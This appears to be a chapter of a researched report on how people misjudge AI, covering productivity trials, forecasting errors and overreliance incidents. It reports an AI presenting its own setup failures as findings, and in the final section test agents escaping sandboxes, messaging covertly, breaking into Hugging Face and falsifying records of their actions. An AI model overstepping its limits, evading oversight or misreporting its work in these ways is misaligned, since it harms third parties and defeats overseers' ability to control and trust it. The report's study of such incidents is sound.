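*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested beliefs about speed and effort instead of accuracy. The researchers ran three experiments with 2,691 participants on 24 short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. In the second experiment, one group predicted how long the tasks would take and, on a seven-point scale, how much mental effort they would need. Another group did the tasks, either alone or with a chatbot.

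| Measure | Alone | With a chatbot | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People expected the chatbot to save them more than seven times as much time as it did. It saved them 7.5 seconds per task on average, and even that could be due to chance. On the easier half of the tasks, it made them ten seconds slower. If easy and harder tasks were equally common, it saved about 25 seconds on the harder ones. People spent more than half of their time with the chatbot writing requests, even though they copied 41% of the requests straight from the instructions.

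The two errors in the table, about time and effort, have different causes. People knew how long the tasks would take them alone but thought the chatbot would be twice as fast as it was. They correctly judged the effort of using the chatbot but expected the tasks to take more effort alone than they did. Some of the demand for AI may therefore come from people underestimating themselves, which is a mistake about h in the earlier model of a single decision.

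Participants also used AI more than people predicted they would. In the first experiment, people said they would use it for 33% of tasks, but those who had the choice used it for 47%. For easy tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. Experience with AI didn't reduce its use, at least within one session. In the third experiment, people who had to use AI for the first two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the later ones, compared with 27.7% for people who had started alone. They also became more inclined to believe that AI was faster.

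This mistake does little harm. Someone who gives a chatbot ten easy tasks a day loses less than two minutes. She may also think the lost time is worthwhile, because the chatbot reduced effort in the second experiment.

### Time saved by programmers

The same mistake does much more harm in professional work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran with 16 experienced programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction in time and machine-learning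 specialists 38%.

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools and 57 programmers. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

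METR considers these figures very weak evidence and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have deterred some. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

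A trial can miss a large effect if programmers leave out the few tasks where AI saves the most time. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each without AI but two hours each with it. All ten take 56 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a reduction of 64%. If she submits only the first eight, the trial will find no effect.

In a progress report from the same month, METR (2026) concluded that recent models probably speed programmers up. If so, programmers who said in early 2025 that AI made them faster were wrong then, but the same claim may have become true within a year. Anyone who still cites the 19% slowdown as the effect of current tools is probably underestimating them.

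A programmer can also judge her own speed correctly but misjudge her team's. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data from 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams up to May 2026. Individual output had grown, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per programmer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster.

AI can also increase workers' speed and the value they create by different amounts. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased each. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken her a week. She hasn't saved a week of work if she would never have spent a week on it, but she does have the dashboard.

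### Forecasts that were too low

AI has often passed tests sooner than forecasters expected. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

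The institute later checked three other forecasts, about tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and specialists about 25%. A single unexpected advance in language models could have upset all four forecasts, so they aren't independent failures. But they all erred in the same direction, and the superforecasters did worse than the specialists despite having better general forecasting records.

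Progress on tests has continued since then. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines. In the paper that introduced it in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, though its access to tools such as web search may account for some of the difference.

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that a model completes in half of its attempts. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. The record at the time was about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called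 her forecast "much too conservative".

It now looks about right. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for publicly available models. Its tasks were new and harder, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with earlier ones. But the measurement that led Cotra to revise her opinion was very uncertain. The plausible range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks were long enough to test it properly.

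Kinniment and colleagues also found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 270 hours in a year, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes the common reading of such curves as a forecast of when AI will replace office workers.

### Forecasts that were too high

By contrast, people have often overestimated how quickly AI would change work and transport. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton was partly right about performance, since the AI outperformed most of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. But he wrongly assumed that AI that read images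 well would soon replace radiologists.

In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla's robotaxis first carried paying passengers in June 2025, with a handful of cars in one city.

Some forecasts of test results were also too high. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over the work of improving itself. By August, commenters in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, were comparing the scenario with events. In the scenario, the best model scored 85% on a programming test that summer, but the actual figure was about 75%. Forecasters' accuracy therefore depends partly on which forecasters one checks.

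| Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | AI reached the standard in July 2025 | Too low |
| Cotra, January 2026: 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year | Up to 27 hours by November, on new tasks | Small so far |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: 85% on a programming test by that summer | About 75% | Too high |
| Economists, 2025: AI cuts programmers' time by 39% | Time rose by 19% | Too high |
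| Musk, 2019: over a million robotaxis in 2020 | First paying passengers in 2025 | Too high |
| Hinton, 2016: stop training radiologists | Hospitals still train them | Too high |

The table is a selection of well-known forecasts, so the number of errors of each kind means little. The subjects of the failed forecasts matter more. The cautious ones were about test scores, while most of the bold ones were about useful results outside tests, such as a passenger getting home or a programmer finishing early.

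### Why useful work lags behind test scores

The research group Epoch AI has tried to measure the difference by giving models its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, that the two best models met 65% of the requirements for an employee's work. They counted this as failure because Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision.

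The model GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI systems but set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the systems could do, which would have misled a manager who read only the summary.

An AI draft that scores 65% may save little time. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours to write. If she starts from a draft that meets 65% of the requirements, she may need two hours to find the faults and five to fix them, so she saves three hours. If the draft meets 95%, she may need only one hour for repairs but still two to look for faults, so she saves seven. She saves all ten only if she can trust the draft without reading it, so the last few points of quality save three hours, as many as the first 65.

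In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and none met Epoch's standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard tests. An employer comparing only those scores would have missed this difference. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes them poor judges of when a task is finished.

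But Epoch's method makes total failure more likely. Its staff removed a basic chart-making task after Claude Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably most of the time, and they now partly automate that step in their own work. If Epoch drops each task once AI can do it, models will always fail the tasks that remain. Two of the Claude models also matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

METR's results in November support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that developers can train models by trial and error on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. This is harder for work such as choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models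 also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Forecasters usually ask about things they can score easily, which are also the things developers can most easily train models to do.

Time horizons are also based on a standard that few employers would accept, since a model fails half of the tasks at its horizon. According to the LessWrong thread, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, but at 25 minutes for 80% reliability. If the same ratio held for a model with a 27-hour horizon, it could do tasks of about five hours with 80% reliability.

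In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their employees' research tasks. Projections based on METR's chart were 33 times as high as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as high as Google's. Those from *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as high as either. Some of the gap may arise because the companies and METR chose different tasks and judged success differently. But a gap this large suggests that the length of task a model can complete in tests isn't the length of job a manager could safely hand over to it.

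By another measure, *AI 2027* was too cautious. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because AI was contributing to the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts this acceleration several months ahead of the scenario. Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

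Both comparisons could be correct. A researcher who gives AI many one-hour tasks a day may work much faster, even if she can't trust it with week-long ones. Someone who waits for AI to do whole jobs before taking it seriously could miss a large change in the speed of research.

### The dispute over normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the lag to last. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will change society over decades, as earlier technologies did. In slides on the essay, Narayanan separates four stages: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, some people adopt the products early, and society then adapts. Language models are a method, for instance, and an AI code editor is a product. He points out that testing a model doesn't show whether products based on it are useful.

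Narayanan and Kapoor studied about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. In their essay, they blame much of the delay in adopting newer methods on safety concerns, because it is hard to foresee how a complex model will behave in every situation. They argue that self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to make each stage of road testing safe before expanding to the next. They also cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

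The AI Futures Project replies that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users rather than the most cautious institutions. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These doctors and legal professionals didn't have to wait for an institution to buy a system and train its staff. The group also thinks that slow adoption by hospitals and courts matters little if AI companies, governments and armed forces adopt AI quickly.

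On driving, it points out that teenagers learn within months. If AI needs decades, it must learn less from each hour of experience, and future systems may learn more. This answers only part of the argument, because learning to drive is a separate problem from showing that a system is safe. A bad teenage driver endangers the people near one car, whereas a fault in a driving program can affect every car that uses it. Regulators would therefore have reason to demand a lot of evidence that a program is safe, even if it learned as fast as a teenager.

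These points stem from a disagreement about how AI will affect its own development. The AI Futures Project expects that within two to ten years of its 2025 reply, AI will improve itself so quickly that its present limits become irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation of AI research to increase gradually, and they think benefits and risks come mainly from using AI, which takes time however fast the methods improve. Adoption inside AI companies has since fit the AI Futures Project's view better, as Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by September 2026. Outside those companies, Epoch's tests and the bugs in programming teams' code fit Narayanan and Kapoor's slower view. None of this evidence establishes what a system much better than today's would do.

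The figures on doctors also bear on overestimation. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Researchers could find this out because hospitals had installed the tool and kept records of who fell ill. But when a doctor consults a chatbot on her own phone, the hospital may not know she used it. If AI spreads as the AI Futures Project describes, many people will rely on it for serious decisions before anyone has tested it on such decisions.

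## Incidents in which people trusted AI too much

When a doctor consults a chatbot on her own phone, other people usually find out only if something goes wrong. The same is true of many lawyers, consultants and police officers who rely on AI. Courts, journalists and volunteers record some of the failures, and their records document harm to real people, which experiments with fictional patients cannot do.

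### How many incidents involve overreliance

Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models classify the 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database using their titles and descriptions. All three classified 147 entries, or 11%, as involving overreliance. That averages about 13 a year from 2015 to 2025, although the yearly number has grown. The researchers told the models to include cases where people followed AI without checking it, failed to supervise it, or left it to make decisions that needed human judgement. The models were to exclude scams, malicious use and errors by a system that nobody had trusted too much.

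One of the researchers then classified 100 entries without seeing the models' labels, and agreed with the models on 78. The models had labelled 37 of the 100 as overreliance. The researcher agreed about 26 of those but found another 11 cases among the remaining 63. If the whole database followed the same pattern, about 103 of the 147 entries labelled as overreliance would be genuine and the models would have missed about 208 others, for a total of 311, or 23%. This estimate is rough because it depends on one person's judgement, and because the paper describes the sample as 50 labelled entries and 50 others, which doesn't match its results. But the true share could plausibly be twice the 11% that the models found.

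Ibrahim and colleagues consider the labels good enough to describe trends but not to compare categories. They also acknowledge that there is little evidence about overreliance on language models in real use, and that the known cases of harm are often isolated. They attribute this partly to a lack of good ways to measure overreliance, and argue that society shouldn't wait for more cases before it acts. The lack of measurement is a good reason to study overreliance more, but it doesn't show that the unmeasured harm is large.

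A second project also uses a language model to sort the same database, but by type of risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports a current total of 1,600 incidents. An older snapshot in the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributed 35% of incidents to malicious actors, mostly fraudsters, and 22% to the failures and limitations of AI systems. For 2025 alone, malicious actors accounted for 57%. TechRound reports a similar pattern from a separate review, in which 179 of the 346 incidents logged in 2025 involved deepfakes (fake but realistic recordings or images of people).

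Most of these deepfake cases aren't examples of overestimation. A father who pays a ransom after hearing a clone of his daughter's voice has, if anything, underestimated how well AI can imitate her. The 22% is more relevant, because nearly all of those incidents involved a system that couldn't do its task reliably. Someone had usually assigned the task and may have expected too much of the system. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents from this cause fell between 2021 and 2025, but the number could still have grown. If such failures rose from 50 of 100 incidents a year to 90 of 300, their share would fall from 50% to 30% even though there were 40 more of them.

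### Invented citations in court

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline. He later testified that he hadn't thought it could make up cases, but it made up at least six. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, he and a colleague submitted purported copies of the rulings, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the fake cases instead of promptly correcting the record.

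Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions from around the world in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. He had found 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Hicks adds that people often represent themselves with AI's help because they can't get a lawyer.

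Specialised software also makes errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up real documents before answering.

For lawyers, the recorded harm is mostly financial. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the list's American entries in October. The median amount in the 158 lawyer entries with a dollar figure was $3,000, and the largest was about $110,000. Clients can have more at stake. A New Mexico lawyer appealed a murder conviction in a filing that contained police testimony invented by ChatGPT, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

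Observers disagree about how serious the problem is. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI. Some recent rulings may not be on his list yet, so the latest figures could rise.

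Hicks describes errors that are harder to see than invented cases. In tests, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on rulings that other courts had set aside. Anyone can search for a case and find that it doesn't exist, but only a lawyer who knows the dispute will notice a missing argument. Charlotin's count could therefore keep falling while the harm to clients grows.

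### A fatal crash on Autopilot

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can keep a car in its lane and adjust its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee later testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake. When he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The Tesla hit a parked car, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

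In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports the appeal, lists the case as pending.

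The two sides disagree about who caused McGee's mistake. The victims' lawyer argued that the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. Tesla replied that McGee had accepted responsibility from the first day, and that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeal court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $129 million.

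In a California case about a driver who died when his Tesla hit a parked fire engine in 2023, another judge called the name "Autopilot" misleading and let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed. Tesla settled in September 2026, so no jury decided the claim, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

The apparent cause of a crash can also be wrong. A Tesla in Texas drove into a home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Someone who counted every fatal crash linked to Autopilot as overreliance would probably have included this one.

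### Arrests after facial recognition matches

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had compared a poor image from the shop's security camera with a database of photographs and returned Williams's old driving licence picture. The printed result carried a warning that it was only a lead and didn't justify an arrest. Before the arrest, police showed his picture, among others, to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked him out, and the police treated this as confirmation.

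Williams spent about 30 hours in custody for a crime he didn't commit. In 2024 Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed to stop arresting people based solely on a facial recognition match. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that police in the United States had wrongly arrested at least eight people after such matches. It also found that 15 police departments had arrested suspects identified by the software when they had no independent evidence against them.

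A line-up is a poor check on facial recognition because the software has already searched for people who look like the culprit. If a database holds ten million faces, and one person in 100,000 looks enough like the thief to fool a witness, the database contains about 100 such people. If the thief isn't in it, every match will be wrong, but a witness may still pick out the person the software matched. Both identifications rest on the same resemblance, so the witness's agreement adds little evidence that the match is right.

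Police forces generally argue that facial recognition software only provides leads and that officers make the mistakes. Detroit's police chief did not overestimate the software, saying in 2020 that it would misidentify people about 96% of the time if used alone. His officers still made an arrest with very little other evidence. Critics reply that warnings on a printout do not replace rules about what evidence an arrest requires.

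### Consultants' reports with invented sources

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte charged the Australian government A$439,000 for a review of the computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. According to the newsletter dustincoledata, the report quoted a Federal Court judge saying things she had never said, misspelled her name, and cited academic papers that didn't exist. After a university researcher noticed the errors, Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and repaid the last instalment of its fee.

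The department relied on consultants who had relied on the model. It is unclear whether anyone at Deloitte believed the citations were real or just didn't check. The known harm is small, since the errors came to light and the government got some money back. The department said the corrections didn't affect the report's findings or recommendations. The researcher disagreed, arguing that nobody could trust recommendations based on such a flawed method. He had a point, because a client pays for conclusions that follow from evidence, and readers can't check whether they do when some of the evidence doesn't exist.

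Other large firms have since made similar mistakes. According to the same newsletter, EY withdrew a report in May 2026 after 16 of its 27 citations turned out to be invented, misattributed or broken. The following month, KPMG withdrew a report on AI (Hale, 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*) after an outside analysis could confirm only five of its 45 citations.

### Wrong answers about voting

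In AP-NORC's October poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 21% of US adults said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot measure before the midterm elections of November 2026. In the nonprofit's test that McQue reported for NPR, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT all gave wrong or outdated answers about voting logistics. Copilot did so in one answer in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten.

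A person who arrives after the polls close because of a chatbot's wrong answer can't vote. The nonprofit tested the chatbots' answers but didn't follow voters, so we can't tell from its figures how many people acted on a wrong answer or whether anyone missed the election. Many voters also receive official notices, which could correct a chatbot's mistake. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

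Unlike Charlotin, the nonprofit has no record of harm. But it can calculate an error rate because it knows how many questions it asked, whereas Charlotin doesn't know how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The deadliest of these cases is also the least certain. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a war against Iran. Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped the American military strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

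Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Each would imply a different mistake. If the target list was out of date, a human analyst using it could have made the same error. If officers ignored a colleague's warning because the software had approved the target, that would be automation bias. If commanders used the system to choose targets faster than anyone could check them, the main error would be theirs, and the officers reviewing targets might have known that some would be wrong.

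Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A person can approve a target without really checking it, so having a human make the final decision doesn't rule out overreliance. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so overreliance on AI remains an allegation.

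### Users' mistakes and organisations' mistakes

Automation bias is a mistake by the user, and premature deployment is a mistake by the organisation. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether an ordinarily careful user could have prevented the harm, and what the organisation could have done differently.

| Case | Could a careful user have prevented it? | What could the organisation have done? |
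|---|---|---|
| Invented court citations | Yes, by looking up each case | Checked filings before they went to court |
| Autopilot crash | Yes, by watching the road | Tesla could have marketed the system differently |
| Facial recognition arrest | Yes, by looking for independent evidence | Required such evidence before any arrest |
| Deloitte's report | Yes, by looking up each source | Checked the sources before delivery |
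| Voting answers | Yes, but only by consulting an official source anyway | AI companies could have sent voters to official sources |
| Minab strike | Unknown | Unknown |

Of these incidents, those in which lawyers file invented citations come closest to pure user error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a lawyer used AI to revise a brief and didn't verify its citations. When the other side pointed out invented quotations, he removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. His firm had a policy on AI and had trained more than 200 employees, and he chaired its AI subcommittee. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and didn't penalise the firm, Brinsa reports.

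The chair of an AI subcommittee had very likely heard of invented citations. He may have known that the tool was unreliable in general but expected it to be right this time, which would be overestimation, or he may not have wanted to spend the time checking, which would not. In 2023 the lawyer in *Mata* could plausibly say that he hadn't known, but after thousands of similar rulings, ignorance is a weaker explanation. As the problem becomes better known, we can infer less from a new case about what the lawyer believed.

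A voter can't spot a wrong poll closing time by reading a chatbot's answer more carefully. She has to look it up elsewhere, and then she no longer needs the chatbot. The companies are in a much better position to learn how often their chatbots are wrong about elections and to decide whether the chatbots should answer such questions at all.

The Tesla verdict shows that a driver's mistake and a company's mistake can contribute to the same death. The jury held McGee, the driver, mainly responsible and Tesla partly responsible. A company's mistake can also affect far more people than one driver's. The US road safety regulator is now investigating how Tesla's driving software performs in poor visibility, and the investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek.

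### What incident counts leave out

To calculate a risk from a number of incidents, we need to know how often people used AI without incident. Charlotin logged 376 cases in the third quarter of 2026, but Vaquill points out that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged, so the list can't provide a rate. The rate would be about one in 270 if people had filed 100,000 documents prepared with AI that quarter, and about one in 27,000 if they had filed ten million.

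In science, researchers have come closer to measuring an error rate by checking references in bulk instead of waiting for complaints. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were invented. That would be about one in 750 if all the references were from 2025, but many were from earlier years, so the true rate for 2025 must be higher. The audit also found that checks by journals and by preprint sites, which publish papers before peer review, catch only a fraction of these errors. Most invented citations probably injure nobody, but there are far more of them than complaints alone would suggest.

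Unreported harm also distorts comparisons between fields. In court, each side has a strong reason to check the other's citations, and judges publish their rulings. A consultancy's private memo has no opposing side to check it. Suppose people notice and report half of the invented citations in court filings but only 1% of those in private memos. If a database holds 100 cases of each, the true totals would be 200 in court filings and 10,000 in memos. The number of incidents recorded in each field therefore depends partly on how closely people check that field's work.

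The hardest thing to establish is what people would have done without AI. Witnesses misidentified innocent people long before facial recognition, and drivers without Autopilot also look for their phones. Suppose 10,000 drivers drop a phone. Without Autopilot, 2,000 of them bend down to find it and 1% of those crash, which makes 20 crashes. With Autopilot, 6,000 feel safe enough to bend down, but only 0.5% of those crash because the system steers for them, which makes 30 crashes. Autopilot halves the risk of each lapse but still causes ten more crashes, because it encourages more lapses. An incident database would show all 30 as Autopilot crashes. If only 3,000 drivers had bent down with Autopilot on, there would have been 15 crashes, five fewer than without it, but the database would still show 15 Autopilot crashes.

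Counting incidents also gives each one the same weight, so a lawyer's $3,000 fine and the deaths of 120 children would each count as one. If investigators conclude that over-reliance on AI led to the Minab strike, that case will matter more than all the invented citations in Charlotin's list.

Finally, the 147 cases of overreliance can't be compared with a similar count of underreliance, because incident databases rarely include people who reject good advice from AI. The overreliance label also doesn't fit an event in which AI did more than its developer expected, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Charlotin's list has a similar gap. A judge may write about an invented citation filed by someone without a lawyer, but the ruling won't mention AI if a litigant refuses to use a chatbot and loses because she never learned of a real case that would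 have helped her.

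## Incidents and tests in which AI did more than expected

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent a piece of software with a known flaw, and the agent has to exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking, to measure the tested models' full ability before deciding what protection they needed. Within a week, hundreds of the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

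### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI relied on isolation to keep the test safe. According to its technical report, each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer with no direct internet connection, and could install software only through an internal service. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and gave them no tool for talking to one another.

These arrangements had been failing since May. Agents in training had begun leaving notes for one another in the software service, and some had used it to reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed this in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

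A week later the agents overloaded the service and it went down. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI made repairs and, believing it had fixed the problem, restarted the tests on July 7, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). By July 8, agents were exchanging messages again by a different method.

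They also found a new way onto the internet. There they came across login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and used these along with previously unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. Between July 11 and 13 they ran commands on dozens of servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for internal services. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

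Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16. The next day OpenAI, which didn't yet know its own agents were behind the attack, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. OpenAI realized that its agents were responsible on July 20, a day after an alert about agents attacking its own research systems.

### What the investigators found

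*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and many of them joined even though they wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

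Many of the agents had received tasks that may be impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scoring program to check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check the method, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

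Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. These falsifications were small trials aimed at the scoring program rather than at people, but the investigators couldn't rule out larger ones they had missed. They had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how well its safeguards and response had worked.

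Even a specialist, Cotra (2026), writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had assumed only that a few agents had escaped separately and were trying to steal answers. She now thinks the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". There is no scale for checking that figure, but her argument doesn't depend on it. She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company. They could then weaken the systems meant to detect them while the company hands over more of its work to AI.

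The July agents made little effort to hide from people, so their behavior is not direct evidence of how well agents could hide. They also interfered with one another, and some refused to take part.

### Underestimated capability or overestimated containment

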